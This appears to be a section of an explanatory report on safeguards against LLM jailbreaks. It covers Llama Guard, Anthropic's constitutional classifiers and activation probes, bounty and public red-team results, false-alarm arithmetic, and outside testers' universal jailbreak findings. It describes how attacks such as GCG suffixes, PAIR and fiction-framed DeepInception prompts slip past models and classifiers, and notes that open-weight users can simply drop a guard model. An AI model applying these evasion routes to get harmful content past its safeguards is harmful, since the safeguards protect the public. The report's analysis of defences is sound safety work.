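GCG, PAIR and DeepInception change the request in very different ways, but each succeeds only if the model writes something harmful. A suffix, a scene about a translator and a story set on a space station could all lead the detective-novel assistant to name the culprit. An output classifier only has to recognise the name, so in principle it works whatever form the attack takes. An input classifier has a harder task because it must detect the harmful request despite the same disguise that got past the model.

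Some answers look harmless without the request. If a reader numbers the suspects and asks for a number, the answer "4" reveals the culprit, but an output classifier would probably let it through. A classifier that reads the request and the answer together has a better chance of catching it.

*Llama Guard* (2023) introduced Llama Guard, a guard model of this kind that several studies used as a judge. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks through Chain of Thought* (2024), it is a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B that classifies requests and answers as two separate tasks. An operator can change its six harm categories by rewriting its instructions instead of retraining it.

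### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of those. The share of blocked requests that really are harmful is

h × c / (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. The table shows the effect of changing f (all the rates are invented).

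| False-alarm rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Raising the catch rate to 100% would stop five more harmful requests a day, while lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would prevent about 9,000 false alarms.

A test set can hide this problem. If half the requests in it are harmful, the classifier in the first row will be right in 99% of the cases it blocks. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms on ordinary traffic.

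### Two detectors and DeepInception's stories

Llama Guard labelled most of DeepInception's stories safe (see the section on success rates), which raises doubts about output classifiers. Li and colleagues also tried a detector from OpenAI, which passed even more of them.

| Answers | Passed by OpenAI's detector | Passed by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-3.5 | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| All from GPT-4 | 100.0% | 96.9% |
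| Most harmful from GPT-3.5 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Most harmful from GPT-4 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Either the detectors missed harm that was told as fiction, as Li and colleagues believe, or GPT-4 overrated stories that contained little harm.

Llama Guard's error rates on other answers allow a rough estimate of how many stories were harmful. In Chao and colleagues' test, it flagged 53% of jailbreaks and 7% of harmless answers. It flagged 11.5% of GPT-3.5's stories, which is what those rates would produce if about 10% were harmful. It flagged only 3.1% of GPT-4's stories, which is below its 7% false-alarm rate and suggests that almost none were harmful.

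This favours the second explanation, but only if Llama Guard works as well on fiction as on plain answers, which is in dispute. The results for the most harmful answers are also inconclusive, because GPT-4 chose those answers too and the round percentages would fit a sample of only ten per model. Llama Guard's categories may also have affected the results, since none is specifically for hacking, the subject of Li and colleagues' main example.

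### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes guard models that Anthropic developed to protect against a narrow set of very serious harms, mainly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a subject.

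The training data comes from a written list of rules:

1. Researchers write a "constitution" that describes permitted and forbidden content. For the detective novel, it might permit questions about the setting and forbid identifying the culprit.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers in every category.
3. A program adds variety by translating and paraphrasing these examples and putting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
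4. The researchers fine-tune an input classifier and an output classifier on all of this, together with ordinary harmless text.

To cover a new kind of harm, the developer changes the rules and generates new examples. The developer also needs the list of permitted content to limit false alarms.

After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, without waiting for a check at the end.

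One high estimate is enough to stop an answer, so what matters in use is the highest estimate so far. But training on the highest estimate from the start can be unstable, because each correction then affects only one token. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one to the other:

training estimate = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

Here ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

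### Thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They told participants how the system worked, gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively participated, for an estimated total of 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, even by combining several jailbreaks. These attackers knew the defence and could adapt to it, so the result is much better evidence than a static test would give. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude's website, so it was far too strict to use.

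An improved version of the classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, was more practical. Sharma and colleagues tested it automatically with a large set of jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is small enough to be chance. False alarms rose more on questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

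The 4.4% comes from prompts written in advance, although some were designed to get past classifiers. A public demonstration in February 2025 let people adapt their attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

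Anthropic points out that the demonstration helped attackers in two ways. They could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would find hard to judge, and the classifiers stayed the same all week. A real service could update its classifiers and investigate users who repeatedly triggered them.

None of these tests gives separate success rates for GCG, PAIR or DeepInception. Sharma and colleagues say that output classifiers mitigate GCG. Some participants in the first test used other language models to help write their attacks, much as PAIR does. Role-play was among the most successful strategies in the demonstration, so fiction can still help against a classifier trained on many styles of jailbreak, though the results don't show how often.

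### Cheaper checks in two stages

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes to the system. The first, an "exchange classifier", reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to get past than the earlier pair of classifiers but took 50% more compute to run.

The second change was to check exchanges in two stages. A classifier that uses little computation screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. A false alarm in the first stage adds only some computation, because the second classifier can still let the answer through.

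The third change was to replace the low-compute classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activity. Studies of PAIR and persona prompts had found strong signs of harm in this activity while a model writes a harmful answer, and a probe can detect them with almost no extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 FLOPs per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion.

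Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is difficult because each label covers a whole answer. Suppose two answers begin with the same plot summary but only one goes on to name the culprit. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared summary as 50% likely to be harmful, although it is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token t a weight in the loss:

weight = exp(z_t) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

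Here z is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens, and a positive score means harmful. A token with a score of 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with a score of −4. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty for scoring the summary as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm in a harmless answer.

The next table compares four versions. An attack is a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

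| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

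There is much weaker evidence that the final system is also the most robust. If it were only as robust as the two-classifier version, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one is unsurprising. Even if it were as vulnerable as the oldest system, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests. But the oldest system in the table already refused only 0.073%, so most of the fall seems to have come before the three changes, although the figures come from different samples of traffic. At a million requests a day, 0.05% is 500 refusals. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so without that stage there could have been 55,000 refusals a day.

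No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, but one may still exist. Participants hadn't found one for the two-classifier version either, but experts working outside the contest did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Getting past a classifier can also make the answers an attacker receives less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a difficult science exam using two techniques that had worked against the oldest system. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one technique and 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that better techniques could reduce accuracy less.

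### False alarms in the products of 2026

A false alarm is less disruptive if the service does something other than refuse. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent flagged requests on some subjects to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

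That limit is 100 times the 0.05% refusal rate of the weapons classifiers, but the two aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests, and Fable's safeguards covered broader subjects, such as cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful work look alike. Anthropic later reduced biology blocks by about 85% to curb false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

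The next version, Fable 5.1, allows a cleaner measurement because Anthropic also offers the same model with fewer safeguards as Mythos 5.1. The software blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark. Anthropic attributed the difference to cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless uses because the company chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

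### What outside testers still find

OpenAI uses a similar combination of trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse. Cunningham and colleagues say OpenAI's first stage checks only whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts. OpenAI says it added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that use the model's internal activity to detect cyber abuse. It also reports that, in its cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Those figures measure the models' own refusals, so they don't show how well the classifiers work.

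The nonprofit FAR.AI compared four developers' safeguards with the same automated attacks in July 2026. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and estimated what finding one would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
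| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $24 in the weakest subject |

The test covers each service as a whole, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from classifiers. The costs are also based on a low-effort attacker with FAR.AI's own tools. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

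Experts with more time have found ways past even the best systems. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Computer Weekly says the time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of some models. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

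Developers' statements are usually narrower than they first appear. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked one known technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks techniques the developer hasn't seen. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which does not rule out less serious ones.

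Grading jailbreaks by severity makes sense if some will always remain. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a scale based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). By those criteria, a published template that works on every subject would be more severe than a prompt that took an expert days to write and gets only one question answered.

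### Hosted services and downloaded models

A classifier protects a model only if the attacker can't switch it off. On a hosted service, the company runs both the model and the classifier, and users see only what the classifier lets through. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own hardware and can leave the classifier out. They can also choose not to calculate a probe's score, or ignore it.

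Sharma and colleagues consider it an advantage that their classifiers require no change to how the model is trained. A developer can add one to a finished model and update it within days of a new attack, but it is just as easy to remove because it is separate from the model. Circuit breakers and deeper refusal training change the model's weights, so a downloaded copy of the model includes them, although further fine-tuning may undo them.

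Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations working in those fields must apply for Mythos. Anthropic can choose which safeguards apply to each customer only because it hosts the model and keeps the weights.

The detective-novel publisher could protect its website by running a guard model beside the assistant, even if the assistant is a freely downloadable model. A reader who made a GCG suffix on their own copy would still have to get the answer past the guard model. But if the publisher also released its fine-tuned assistant, readers could run it without the guard model, and only the assistant's training would keep it from naming the culprit.
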